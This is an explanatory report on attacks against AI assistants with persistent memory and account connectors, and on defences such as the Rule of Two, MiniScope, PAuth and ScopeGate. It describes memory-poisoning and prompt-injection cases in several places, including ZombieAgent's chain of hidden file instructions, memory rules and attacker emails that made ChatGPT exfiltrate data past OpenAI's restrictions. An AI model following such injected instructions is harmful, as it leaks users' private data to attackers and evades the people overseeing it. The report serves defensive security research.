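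For comparison, the team also planted a standard prompt injection from an existing benchmark, written to take over the current session. The agents stored it about as often as GhostWriter's messages, but it affected a later task in at most 16.7% of cases, mainly because later requests rarely retrieved it.

GhostWriter's results come from conditions that favoured the attacker. The user always made the kind of request the attacker had prepared for, and the memory held only a week of other content alongside the hostile entry. The agents were research systems, and the team changed how MemoryOS saves its actions. Torres and colleagues also propose a defence, AM-Sentry, that screens memories when the agent saves and retrieves them.

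### MINJA with a memory that is already in use

A January 2026 study re-examines MINJA, an attack in which an ordinary user poisons a shared memory through queries alone, and shows how much the memory's earlier contents can matter. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reports that the original experiments had success rates of 98.2% for storing the hostile records and 76.8% for the later attack.

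Sunil, Sinha and colleagues repeated the attack on an agent that answers questions about hospital records (*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, 2026). All staff share the agent's memory, and the agent uses similar past queries as examples. The attacker submits queries claiming that one patient's data has moved to another patient's record. If the attack works, a colleague who later asks about the first patient gets the second patient's data.

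The researchers tried 50 versions of the hostile claim, first with an empty memory. They then added six correct entries, two of them about the first patient, and finally let the agent retrieve more entries for each question.

| Existing correct entries | Entries retrieved | Attack success, GPT-4o-mini | Attack success, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Up to 3 | 62% | 53% |
| Six | Up to 3 | About 6% | 0% |
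| Six | Up to 5 | 20% | 13% |
| Six | Up to 10 | 38% | 27% |

Six entries were enough to defeat most attacks. This agent ranks entries by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. A correct query about the first patient is closer to the new question than a hostile query that names both patients, so it takes one of the top three places. Raising the number of hostile queries from two to four made little difference because they still ranked too low.

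Retrieving more entries brought the attack back. In the last row, the ten places held all six correct entries and all four hostile ones. With GPT-4o-mini, the hostile claim then always got through, but the attack succeeded only 38% of the time, compared with 62% when the memory held only hostile entries. Correct entries therefore appear to help both by pushing hostile entries out of the context and by competing with those that remain.

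The test used only one pair of patients and two older models. Sunil and colleagues expect a real hospital system with millions of records to be much harder to poison, but they didn't test one. GhostWriter was also tested on a memory with legitimate contents and still did well. Both attacks use a claim that something has changed, so the difference in results probably comes from how the agents search their memory. The agents in the GhostWriter test searched by meaning, and the attacker had worded the message to match that kind of search.

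### Over weeks of use

An assistant's memory of a user fills up over months, which should dilute a single hostile entry. Yang and colleagues followed agents through up to 60 sessions with tasks from several areas. In four of the five memory systems, the hostile text affected fewer tasks over time. In the fifth, Letta, it continued to affect about 15% of tasks because Letta supplies a block of core memory in every session. When memory already held harmless conversations, the hostile text affected no tasks in Letta, perhaps because it rarely reached that block.

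A low rate per task can still add up over a run. With those fuller memories, Memora's agent acted on the hostile text in only 5.3% of later tasks, but it did so at least once in 45% of runs.

Hostile text can also spread to new memory entries. When an agent retrieves the text and acts on it, the record of that session is saved to memory and may repeat the instruction. Yang and colleagues found that, of the sessions that retrieved any hostile text, 18% to 40% retrieved at least one of these later entries, depending on the memory system. After the attack was refined, the range was 37% to 63%. Several entries that repeat the same instruction can look like an established practice, and a user who deletes the original may leave the later ones in place.

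### How memory and connectors multiply each other

If an assistant has memory but no connectors, a poisoned entry can distort its advice. If it has connectors but no memory, an injected instruction can make it use the accounts available in that session. If it has both, an instruction that arrives today can make it use whatever it can reach next month, including accounts the user hasn't connected yet.

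*When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) gives an example. The user hands the agent an outside document and asks a harmless question about it that doesn't involve the calendar, and the agent stores a rule hidden in the text. When the user later asks for a new calendar event, the agent retrieves the rule and adds the attacker's account as an attendee, so the invitation sends the private details to the attacker.

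A simple count shows how quickly such combinations grow. Suppose an assistant has:

- four sources that strangers can write to: incoming mail, calendar invitations, shared documents and web pages
- five private stores: the mailbox, files, calendar, contacts and notes
- three exits: sending mail, sharing a file and opening a web address

A theft needs one source, one private store and one exit, so there are 4 × 5 × 3 = 60 possible routes. Removing one exit leaves 4 × 5 × 2 = 40, while removing one source leaves 45 and removing one private store leaves 48. Removing an exit eliminates the most routes because there are fewer exits than sources or private stores. If the user connects a team chat where outside guests can post, the chat adds one of each, which doubles the original 60 routes to 5 × 6 × 4 = 120.

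The number of routes explains why a user who approves each connector separately can easily underestimate their combined effect. It doesn't measure risk, because some routes may be nearly impossible and an attacker needs only one that works.

An obvious remedy is to split the work. The assistant reads strangers' text in one session with no access to private accounts, and uses the accounts in another session that contains no strangers' text. Neither session then has a complete route, unless a memory written in the first is loaded in the second:

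| | Sources | Private stores | Exits | Routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading session alone | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Account session alone | 0 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Both sessions, joined by memory | 4 | 5 | 3 | 60 |

Dana's changed address fits this pattern. The assistant can learn it in a session with no private access and use it in a later session that reads nothing from outside. Memory therefore makes all 60 combinations possible again, though this route is less reliable than a direct one because the agent must store the text, retrieve it and act on it.

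Xie and colleagues compare the problem to stored cross-site scripting, a web attack in which someone saves hostile code on a site, for example in a comment, and the code runs when another visitor opens the page. The site's owner can't prevent this by watching only the attacker's visit, because the harm happens during another person's visit. Xie and colleagues argue that security for agents should also cover what the system keeps between sessions, including the conditions under which stored text may influence later work.

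### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warns against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can trick an agent with all three into fetching the data and sending it out. Willison, a software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", notes that vendors usually respond to a reported attack by blocking the route used to send data out. No vendor can do this for users who combine tools from different makers, so he advises those users to avoid combining all three.

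Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar idea into a design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three without starting a new session, the agent needs supervision, such as a person who approves its actions. For an email assistant, a developer could drop A by letting it read mail only from trusted senders, drop B by running it in a test environment without real data, or restrict C by having a person check any draft to an untrusted recipient before it is sent.

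The trifecta covers poisoned memory if it is applied to the whole agent. Willison defines exposure as any mechanism that could make an attacker's text available to the model, which includes a memory written from a stranger's email. But by this standard, almost any assistant with memory, a mailbox and permission to send is unsafe, whatever it is currently reading. The trifecta also addresses only the theft of private data, so it doesn't cover a poisoned memory that makes an assistant recommend the wrong accounting software.

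The Rule of Two counts properties per session, so it can miss an attack that memory carries from one session to another. In the split arrangement, the reading session has A but lacks B, and the account session has B and C but appears to lack A. Both sessions satisfy the rule even though the contract still goes to the stranger.

The rule's wording leaves some room to fix this. Meta describes a new session as one "with a fresh context window", and a window that opens with text derived from a stranger's email isn't really fresh. If the developer counts such a memory as untrustworthy input, the account session has all three properties and needs supervision. Meta also tells developers to focus on breaking the path from A through B to C, which here runs across both sessions. But applying the rule this way requires a record of which memories came from outside, and many memory systems don't keep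 a reliable one.

In an annotated copy of Meta's post *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a security researcher asks whether "change state" includes the agent's own internal state. The researcher guesses that it doesn't, but considers the point crucial for agents that keep persistent notes. Even if a memory write counted as a change of state, the reading session would have only A and C, so the rule would still allow it.

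Willison welcomed the rule in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) but later objected that Meta's diagram marks the combination of untrustworthy inputs and changing state as safe. That combination can do harm without any private data, for example when a reading session writes to memory. Meta warns that its rule doesn't cover every threat, and that a design that satisfies it can still fail if a user approves a warning without reading it.

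Letting the assistant send only to trusted recipients would stop the contract from reaching the stranger, as long as the list of recipients doesn't come from the assistant's memory.

### ZombieAgent

Radware's *ZombieAgent* shows how an attack on ChatGPT can use memory and connectors together. Radware researcher Zvika Babo found it after the company's earlier work on ShadowLeak, an attack that stole data through the Gmail connector in a single session.

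OpenAI had anticipated the combination and restricted it in two ways. Once ChatGPT had used a connector, it couldn't use memory in the same chat, so an instruction in an email couldn't go straight into memory. ChatGPT also couldn't open an attacker's web address that came from memory.

The first restriction worked in only one direction. ChatGPT could still read its memory first and use a connector afterwards. A file that the user shared in the chat could also create, change or delete memories. Babo combined these gaps:

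1. The user shares a file that contains hidden instructions, and ChatGPT saves two rules to memory.
2. One rule makes ChatGPT look for a particular email from the attacker whenever the user sends a message, and follow the instructions there. The other makes it save any sensitive information the user shares.
3. In later chats, ChatGPT reads the rules, opens Gmail through the connector and follows the attacker's email. It sends out private data before it answers the user.

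The memory referred to an email instead of containing the full attack. The web addresses came from the mailbox, so the restriction on addresses from memory didn't apply. An attacker could presumably also change the instructions by sending another email, without touching the memory again. OpenAI had separately stopped ChatGPT from adding data to the web addresses it opened, and Babo found a way around that too.

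Meta's Rule of Two would have required supervision of the later chats even without the memory, because they had all three properties: ChatGPT read a stranger's email, had access to private data and could send that data out. The memory made the attack persistent. ShadowLeak worked only when the user asked about their email, but here, once the user had shared one file, any message in any new chat could start the theft.

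Radware also demonstrated an attack that does harm without sending data out. It changed the medical history in ChatGPT's memory so that ChatGPT gave dangerous advice. In another version, which didn't need memory, the hostile email made ChatGPT collect addresses from the inbox and send them to the attacker's server, which could then email the same attack to each address.

Babo reported the flaws on 26 September 2025 through Bugcrowd, which handles such reports for OpenAI. Three days later he sent an improved version, which Radware says had a 100% success rate, though it doesn't give the number of attempts. OpenAI fixed the vulnerability on 16 December, and Radware published its findings on 8 January 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* (2026).

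Radware doesn't explain whether OpenAI closed the path from memory to connectors or only the route by which data left. OpenAI has since loosened the separation between the two features, and ChatGPT may now save information from connected apps to memory.

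## How a token's permissions can be narrowed to the task

Most of the attacks on connectors relied on permissions that the user had granted for another purpose. If a token allowed only what the current task required, an attacker using an injected instruction or a poisoned memory would have fewer permissions to exploit. But OAuth has no standard way to describe a whole task.

### Scopes name kinds of operation, tasks need particular calls

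Sharma and colleagues' example of a $100 transfer to Bob showed that a scope doesn't specify the values a task needs. Narrower scopes only partly help. A bank could define a scope for transfers of up to $500, but it would need a separate scope for every other limit, every recipient and every combination of the two. Some values also aren't known when the user grants permission. If the user asks an agent to pay a quarter of their credit card balance, the agent has to look up the balance before it can calculate the amount.

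The user could instead approve every call and its values. Sharma and colleagues expect people to tire of this and turn on automatic approval, after which the check no longer protects them.

MiniScope keeps existing scopes but selects the smallest set a task needs, while PAuth checks the values in each call.

### How MiniScope selects scopes

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that sits between an agent and the user's accounts. The program works with methods, the individual operations a service offers to other programs, such as listing messages.

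1. MiniScope reads each service's public documentation, which lists the scopes that authorise each method. If one scope allows everything that another does and more, MiniScope places it higher in a hierarchy.
2. When the user makes a request, the agent submits a plan of the calls it intends to make.
3. A solver finds the cheapest set of scopes that covers the plan, taking into account what the user has already granted.
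4. If the plan needs new scopes, MiniScope asks the user, who can allow them always, for this session, once or not at all.
5. The agent receives a session token that works only with MiniScope, which keeps the real credentials.
6. MiniScope checks every call against the granted scopes. It forwards permitted calls with the real credential and rejects the rest.

The hierarchy has to be based on the methods each scope allows, because scope names can mislead. In Google Calendar, the scope for reading events sounds broader than the one for reading public events, but it allows fewer methods. Services often accept several scopes for the same method. Google Calendar does so for 24 of its 37 methods, so the solver has to choose among them.

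It makes that choice by integer linear programming, a method for finding the combination of items with the lowest total cost when each item is either in or out. The variable *x*ᵥ is 1 if the solver selects scope *v* and 0 if it doesn't, and cost(*v*) is the number of methods that *v* allows. The solver minimises the sum of cost(*v*) × *x*ᵥ over all scopes, provided that each planned call has at least one selected scope that covers it.

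Suppose a plan contains two calls and the service offers three scopes:

| Scope | Planned calls it covers | Other methods it allows | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Call 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | Call 2 | 3 | 4 |
| C | Calls 1 and 2 | 4 | 6 |

Selecting the narrowest scope for each call gives A and B, which have a combined weight of 3 + 4 = 7. C alone has a weight of 6, so the solver selects C.

Adding method counts in this way can include a method twice. If A's two other methods are also among B's three, A and B together allow only five different methods, but their counts still add up to 7, so the solver would select C, which allows six. A simple count also gives deleting a mailbox the same weight as reading a label. Developers can replace this measure with their own.

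In one example from Zhu and colleagues, the user asks for a reply to the latest email about an event, and MiniScope requests read-only access to Gmail. The email contains an instruction to delete the message after replying. When the agent adds the deletion to its plan, MiniScope asks the user for full access to Gmail, and the user can refuse.

This works only if the user notices that the second request is too broad. The solver finds the smallest set of scopes for the agent's plan, but that plan may differ from what the user wanted. If a poisoned memory is already in the context when the agent writes its first plan, that plan may include the attacker's call. The user then never sees a narrower request to compare it with.

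### What the tests of MiniScope found

Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on ten applications, including Gmail, Slack, Notion and Zoom, each with between 32 and 247 methods. They used requests written by a language model because they had no suitable records of real ones.

The MiniScope paper also compares MiniScope's scope selections with those made by language models. GPT 5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash matched MiniScope's answer in 70–83% of cases, while two open models matched it in 20–34%. The models did worst with complicated hierarchies and with tasks that involved several applications. MiniScope's own cost measure defined the right answer, so the test shows that models are unreliable at this calculation but doesn't show that MiniScope's selections are the safest.

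MiniScope added 1–6% to running time, excluding the time users took to answer its questions. Having a model select the scopes added much more time. In tasks across several applications, it raised the total from about 5 seconds to about 20 and cost around $0.06 more per request.

The solver also showed that some connectors for ChatGPT and Claude requested more than they needed. Zhu and colleagues compared the scopes that each connector requested with the actions it offered:

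| Connector | ChatGPT: methods allowed | ChatGPT: methods under the smallest set | Claude: methods allowed | Claude: methods under the smallest set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 50 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Google Calendar | 12 | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| Google Drive | 27 | 27 | 45 | 27 |
| Notion | 32 | 13 | 32 | 29 |
| Dropbox | 44 | 25 | Not tested | Not tested |

Six of the nine connectors had more access than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail and Calendar connectors were advertised as read-only, but their scopes also allowed changing and deleting emails and events. Claude's Google Drive connector had an optional scope that allowed changing and deleting files. The extra access matters most if someone steals the token, because the thief can call any method its scopes allow, even those the assistant doesn't offer. These figures date from December 2025, and the vendors have since changed their connectors.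 For example, Claude's Gmail connector can now send mail.

To estimate how often MiniScope would interrupt people, Zhu and colleagues had a model write three months of typical Gmail requests, then simulated four kinds of user. MiniScope asked for confirmation on 18–60% of requests, depending on the user. It asked a simulated security-conscious user to confirm about a quarter as often as a system that asked about each method separately.

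The simulation involved no real people, so it can't show whether users would read or understand the questions. It does show that the protection can weaken if a user always selects "Always allow". The simulated user who did this saw only a few questions at the start, after which the agent had every permission it had requested.

MiniScope does not cover attacks that stay within the scopes the user has granted. An injected instruction can still make the agent use another method in the same scope, or the same method with different values. If the user has allowed sending mail, MiniScope won't stop the agent from sending Dana's contract to the stranger whose address is in memory.

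### Some tasks have no smallest set of permissions

MiniScope always returns an answer, but a task may not have a single smallest set of permissions. Two sets are incomparable if each allows something the other doesn't. If neither can be reduced without making the task impossible, the rule "grant the least" doesn't determine which to grant. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) checked for such cases in Google's and Microsoft's published permission tables.

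This happened in 3.2% of tasks built from Google's tables and about 30–33% of those built from the tables for Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft 365 data. Xu generated the tasks from how the tables group their methods, so the rates don't show how often an assistant would encounter the problem in practice.

For example, either of two scopes is enough to read information about a project in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service. The first allows 286 methods in 10 services, including some that change BigQuery data. The second allows 565 methods in 27 services but is read-only. By a measure that counts methods, like MiniScope's, the first scope is the better choice, but someone worried about damage would choose the second.

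Microsoft rates the privilege level of its permissions from 1 to 4, but these ratings often don't distinguish between competing sets of permissions. The competing sets had the same level in 67.4% of comparisons under one of the two main ways of granting permissions, and in 74.4% under the other. In one case, a permission that gave access to 355 endpoints (addresses that accept requests) had the same level as one that gave access to 11.

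Six advanced models in Xu's study almost always avoided permission sets that were plainly too large. In 99.0% of 1,708 decisions, they chose a set that couldn't be reduced. But in 22.1% of decisions, another option was at least as good on every risk measure: the number of operations, the number that change data, the services reached and the administrative powers included. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the permission.

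### The same request under broad and narrow tokens

Even an imperfect limit can stop an injected instruction that asks for something outside the task. To measure this, Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, recorded the request a model made after reading hostile text, then sent the identical request with a broad token and with narrow ones. Any difference in the outcome therefore came from the permissions, not from chance variation in the model's response.

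The main test had 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, mail and payments. After the models read hostile text, 8.9% to 37.8% of their valid requests led to a harmful action with the broad token, depending on the model. With the narrow tokens, none did, and the service didn't refuse any permitted request.

The five models were small and ran on a local computer, so the rates for the broad token don't represent current commercial assistants. The zero rate for the narrow tokens is partly a result of the test's design, because Hagverdiyev wrote a list of permitted actions and resources for each task, and the attacks involved something outside that list. The test shows that a service can enforce a good list, but not how a real system would produce one.

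A program outside the agent could write the list. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) uses a classifier that predicts the full set of permissions from the task description. An agent that later reads a hostile email can't influence the prediction. For the supplier briefing, a classifier like this could let the assistant read the calendar and mailbox but not send mail, which would remove one way for data to leave.

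Noyan, in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, suggests combining such a classifier with a maximum set of permissions for each job role and a list of forbidden combinations. Forbidding a combination could block an attack route that no single permission creates. Noyan provides 600 example tasks labelled with the permissions they need, but does not test whether the full design works.

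### How PAuth checks the values in a call

PAuth, designed by Sharma and colleagues, uses the task as the permission. Each service determines from the user's request which call it should receive and with what values.

In one example, a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of their Citi balance from their Chase account. The user signs the text of the task so that the agent can't alter it, and both banks receive a copy. At each bank, a language model translates the task into a short program. The model sees the task and the available tools but no web pages or emails, so an attacker can't inject instructions through those.

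Ordinary software extracts from this program what Sharma and colleagues call a natural-language slice, a description of the call that the bank should expect. The bank doesn't run the program itself. Chase's slice describes a transfer from the user's account to Citi, equal to a quarter of the Citi balance. If the task has a condition, such as paying only when the balance is over $1,000, the slice includes that too.

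Chase still needs the correct balance, and the agent might supply a false one. So when the agent asks Citi for the balance, Citi returns it in a signed "envelope" that also records which request produced the number. The agent passes the envelope to Chase with the transfer request. Chase checks the signature, divides the balance by four and compares the result with the requested amount.

If the balance is $400, Chase accepts a $100 payment to Citi. Before accepting a payment of $101, or of $100 to anyone else, it must ask the user about that specific payment. An ordinary OAuth token for transfers would permit all three payments.

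Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks in banking, Slack, travel, office work and shopping. They also tested it on 634 adversarial calls, which changed a value, used a tool the task didn't need or skipped a condition. PAuth accepted all 100 tasks and blocked all 634 adversarial calls. The service would ask the user about a blocked call, so a user who clicks through the question could still approve a harmful one.

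PAuth could spare users many questions. Of the 100 tasks, 44 needed at least three calls and 26 needed at least five, and without PAuth a careful user would have to check the values in each call. The translation cost $0.002 to $0.038 per task, depending on the model, and each service involved has to pay for its own translation.

### What PAuth assumes

The researchers rewrote tasks that were vague or referred to information elsewhere, and the perfect score applies to the set with those changes. With the original wording, only 71 of the 100 tasks ran without a question to the user. For example, one original task asked the agent to add a new colleague to "the necessary channels" in Slack, while the rewritten version named the colleague and the channels.

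Many everyday requests are even less specific. "Prepare me for tomorrow's meeting" doesn't identify which emails the assistant should read. PAuth also treats anything a language model writes during the task as unpredictable, so no value in a call can be matched against it. If the user asks for a reply to an email without dictating it, the mail service can't work out the text in advance and has to ask. PAuth is much better suited to payments and bookings than to open-ended office work.

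Values from memory cause a similar problem. If the user asks the assistant to send Dana the contract, the mail service doesn't know Dana's address. The service can ask the user for it, or the agent can add it to the task and highlight it for the user to confirm before signing. Either way, the user sees the address from memory and has to notice if it belongs to the stranger. Sharma and colleagues list careful review of every task among the assumptions PAuth depends on.

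PAuth relies on each service's model to translate the task accurately. GPT-4.1 did so for all 100 tasks, as did three other models on the parts of the benchmark they were tested on, and two authors checked the resulting slices by hand. A mistake will usually cause an unnecessary question, because PAuth permits only calls that match a rule. Sharma and colleagues consider it extremely unlikely that a mistaken rule would match a harmful call by chance. However, the agent and the service may use similar models and misread a sentence in the same way, and the service would then accept the wrong call.

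Each service also has to see the text of the task, including parts that concern other services. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill and email a doctor about it, the bank may learn about the doctor.

PAuth needs every service involved to adopt it. A service that hasn't adopted it still accepts calls as before and doesn't sign its values, so if Citi hasn't adopted PAuth, Chase has no signed balance to check. An organisation can put a trusted proxy in front of such a service to hold its OAuth token and do the checks. This allows gradual adoption, but anyone who takes over the proxy can bypass PAuth.

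PAuth works as an add-on for MCP servers and needs no changes to their existing tools. Sharma and colleagues tested it with mock services and synthetic data, and it remains a research prototype.

### Which other limits exist and which are in use

Other standards and proposals limit different parts of what an agent can do:

| Approach | What it limits | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary OAuth scopes | Kinds of operation | In wide use |
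| Step-up scopes | Kinds of operation, which the user grants as the need arises | In the MCP specification, with uneven support in applications |
| Rich Authorization Requests | Particular values, fixed when the user approves | Published OAuth standard that the MCP specification doesn't include |
| Token exchange | What another program or agent may do on the user's behalf | Published OAuth standard, planned for wider use in MCP |
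| Tokens that the holder can narrow | What an agent passes on to another agent | Working prototypes |
| Per-call checks | Values in each call, under rules that an operator writes | Available as open-source code, but not a default in the frameworks tested |
| Control over acquired resources | Whether an agent may use something it has just obtained | Research prototype |

**Rich Authorization Requests**, an OAuth standard from 2023, let an application request permission for a specific operation, such as a payment of $100 to Bob. This narrows the permission to the task when the task is a single payment and the user already knows the amount and recipient. It doesn't work when the amount is still unknown, such as a quarter of a balance that nobody has looked up. Sharma and colleagues also note that a task with many calls would again require many approvals.

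**Token exchange** lets a program trade one token for another, for example when a main agent gives part of a job to a second agent. The new token can have fewer permissions, but only the authorization server can issue it. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) proposes tokens that an agent can narrow without contacting that server. Each agent in the chain adds a signed block with its own limits, and a block that tries to widen the earlier limits makes the token invalid. The prototype rejected all 600 attacks in tests. This design can prevent a second agent from gaining extra authority, but somebody still has to choose the right limits for the task.

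Companies can also use Enterprise-Managed Authorization, an MCP extension that became stable in 2026. According to Descope, it lets a company's login system decide which applications may connect to which MCP servers for which employees, without showing each employee a consent screen. This could help prevent incidents like the one at Vercel, where an employee seems to have granted broad access to an outside product. The extension doesn't narrow an approved connection to a particular task.

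### Step-up scopes grow but don't shrink

Of the narrower permissions designed for agents, step-up scopes are the closest to everyday use. The Model Context Protocol (2025) added them in its November release, and the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the current process:

1. The assistant contacts an MCP server without a token. The server replies with the scopes that the request needs, and the assistant asks the user for those.
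2. When a later call needs more, the server refuses it and names the missing scopes.
3. The assistant asks for a new token that combines the old scopes with the missing ones, then tries the call again.

If the server names no scopes in its first reply, the assistant requests every scope on the server's published list. That list is supposed to cover only basic functions, so the user's protection depends on whoever wrote the list.

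WunderGraph's *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization* describes an application that requested only the scopes missing from its latest call. Each new token lacked the earlier scopes, so the application requested permission in an endless loop. The July 2026 specification avoids this by having applications request the old and new scopes together.

The drawback of the step-up process is that it doesn't remove a scope when a task ends, so permissions accumulate. A user working through one server might ask for a briefing on Monday, a reply to an email on Tuesday and the deletion of a file on Wednesday. By Thursday, the token may allow reading, sending and deleting, even if the day's only task is another briefing. Step-up makes the first grant smaller, but after months of use an assistant could have nearly as much access as if the user had granted everything at the start.

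Step-up also can't be used to get the user's confirmation for an action that an existing scope already covers. WorkOS gives the example of an agent that tries to delete a company's live database with an administrator scope granted three hours earlier. Because the scope is sufficient, MCP gives the server no standard way to require a new confirmation. The assistant may still prompt the user, depending on its settings.

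Support in applications has been uneven. In February 2026, a user of the coding tool Cursor reported in *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* (2026) that the tool offered no way to add a missing scope during a session, so the user had to log out completely and grant access again. Anthropic announced in *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) that it was adding support for the new specification across Claude's products.

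According to the Model Context Protocol's August 2026 roadmap, authorization still centres on a person approving access in a browser. Planned additions include standard ways for an agent to act for an absent user and to give other agents narrower authority, partly through token exchange.

### Checking each call against an operator's rules

An application can also check the values in a tool call itself, without waiting for Google or a bank to change anything. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined three toolkits for building agents for such checks: LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which handles payments. All three let developers choose which tools an agent can use, but by default none checked whether the values in a call were allowed.

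Mellafe Zuvic's program, ScopeGate, adds this check between the model and the tools. It applies five rules:

- The operator's policy must list the tool.
- Restricted values, such as the account that receives a payment, must be on an approved list.
- Any amount of money must be a valid number within a set limit.
- Where the policy requires it, an action must carry an identifier that prevents it from running twice.
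- ScopeGate refuses anything that doesn't pass all the other checks, including calls that cause an error.

In a demonstration with mock payments, a call tried to change a merchant's payout account to the attacker's. LangChain's default setup carried it out, while ScopeGate blocked it because the account wasn't on the approved list. ScopeGate also blocked all 48 prepared attempts to get around its rules and all 29 unauthorised calls from a model with access to the reasons its earlier attempts had failed. An earlier version accepted a "not a number" value as a payment amount, a flaw that Mellafe Zuvic fixed after the prepared attempts exposed it.

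ScopeGate didn't refuse any of ten legitimate calls, but even if those calls were a random sample, the true refusal rate could be as high as about 26%, at the 95% confidence level.

A company that pays a stable group of suppliers can keep an approved list fairly easily, but a personal assistant that emails new people every week would need its list updated constantly. If the assistant made those updates itself, the list would no longer restrict whom it could email. Mellafe Zuvic requires that no part of the policy come from a model's output at any stage. The approved addresses therefore can't come from an assistant's memory, since a poisoned entry could add the attacker's address.

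### When an agent obtains new access

All these limits apply to accounts and tools that already exist, but an agent can also create new ones. It may open an account, rent a computer or receive a key to another service, any of which may give it more power than the user expected.

*Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a task that may spend $20 on one computer that can only read data. The agent's order passes every check on the purchase because the price, recipient and permission to order are all correct. But the provider delivers a computer with an administrator's credential, which gives the agent far more access than the task allowed.

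One design keeps a new resource in quarantine, where the agent can't use it, while a separate program gets reliable information from the provider about what the resource can do. The system then decides whether to activate it, taking into account everything else the agent has obtained. Four accounts might be too many even if they are free. A refund doesn't count as removing access if the credential still works.

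In tests, the rules accepted all 20 safe sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. In a further 18 cases with Docker, which runs software in isolated containers, both safe cases finished and none of the 16 unsafe ones started a container without permission. Zhu and Wang chose these cases themselves and built the system around the same rules, so the results mainly show that the software works as designed.

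The design also requires every new credential to pass through the quarantine. If a provider sends a working key directly to the agent, the agent can use it before anyone has checked what it allows.

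## When users are asked for consent and what their approval covers

Limits such as MiniScope and PAuth still leave some decisions to the user, who has to decide whether to approve a missing scope or a value that doesn't match the task. The protection depends on whether the user reads the question and can spot a wrong answer. Assistants on the market ask simpler questions, and Anthropic has been asking fewer of them.

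### Four confirmation patterns

An assistant can ask for approval once when the user connects a service, before every call, only before risky actions, or never. Most products combine a consent screen at connection with one of the other patterns.

| When the assistant asks | What the user sees | What the approval authorises | Attack that passes through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, at connection | The service's consent screen, with a list of permissions | Every operation within those scopes until the user disconnects the account | An injected email that makes the assistant search or forward mail |
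| Before every call | A card that describes the proposed action | That action, unless the user picks a broader button | A call that looks right, such as a contract sent to a false address from memory |
| Only before risky actions | A card for some actions and nothing for the rest | Whatever the software rates as safe, plus what the user approves | A harmful action that resembles part of the task |
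| Never | Nothing until the action has happened | Everything the tools and tokens permit | Any injected instruction that the model follows |

ChatGPT's settings cover most of this range. According to OpenAI, under "Always ask", ChatGPT asks before it reads from an app or changes anything. "Allow read actions" lets it read without asking, and the default, "Allow low-risk actions", also lets it make changes that it rates as low-risk. With "Allow all actions", ChatGPT can carry out any supported action without asking. OpenAI warns that this option carries elevated risk and leaves it out of the standard account-wide menu, but may offer it for a single app or account. OpenAI lists similar choices for business workspaces, including "Never ask".

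A setting that asks for the user's approval only before the assistant changes something would probably not have stopped ShadowLeak, Radware's attack on Deep Research, because reading mail and opening a web address changed nothing in the Gmail account.

Users can also approve more than the action a prompt describes. A user who wants to send one email through ChatGPT may see "Always allow" beside "Allow once", and clicking "Always allow" permits supported future actions through that account. OpenAI doesn't offer this button to members of managed workspaces, or for actions that need additional safety review.

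Claude's browser extension has three modes, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*. In "Manually approve", the newer side panel asks before each action, and the user can allow it once or allow everything on that website. The older panel presents a plan that names the sites Claude will use, and the user approves the plan as a whole. Such a plan might have interrupted the attack on Comet, since Gmail would not belong in a plan for summarising a Reddit page. It would offer less protection when the task requires Gmail.

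In "Skip all approvals" mode, Claude doesn't pause to ask, and no software checks its actions. Yet the same guide lists actions that need explicit permission in every mode, including changing permission settings and granting authorizations, and doesn't reconcile the two statements. The guide also prohibits Claude from completing instructions found in emails or web content, but Claude can obey that rule only when it recognises such instructions, so the original problem of recognising them remains.

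The third mode, "Automatically approve", is the default in the newer panel. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced the same approach for the company's coding agent from 14 August, and for most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans from late October. A classifier compares each action with the user's request and blocks any that seem unsafe or don't match it. After a block, Claude looks for another way to do the task or asks the user. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

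Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports tests that used attacks from professional testers. Of the attacks that reached Claude Opus 5, 3.8% succeeded without extra safeguards, and none succeeded with probes and a classifier added. With both safeguards, 0.3% of attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic describes all of these as low-severity.

A classifier of this kind has most trouble with actions that fit the task. *Mind the Web* (2025) notes that attackers can often present a hostile action as part of the user's request, while an obviously critical action, such as opening the camera, is more likely to trigger a prompt. For example, if the user asks the assistant to send Dana the contract, sending it to the address saved in memory for Dana matches the request even when that address belongs to a stranger.

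### How people respond to repeated prompts

Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic, but reject 39% of the plans it presents. The high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands are probably safe. The comparison shows that people engage more with plans, but not that they're better at finding attacks in them, since someone may reject a plan because they prefer another approach.

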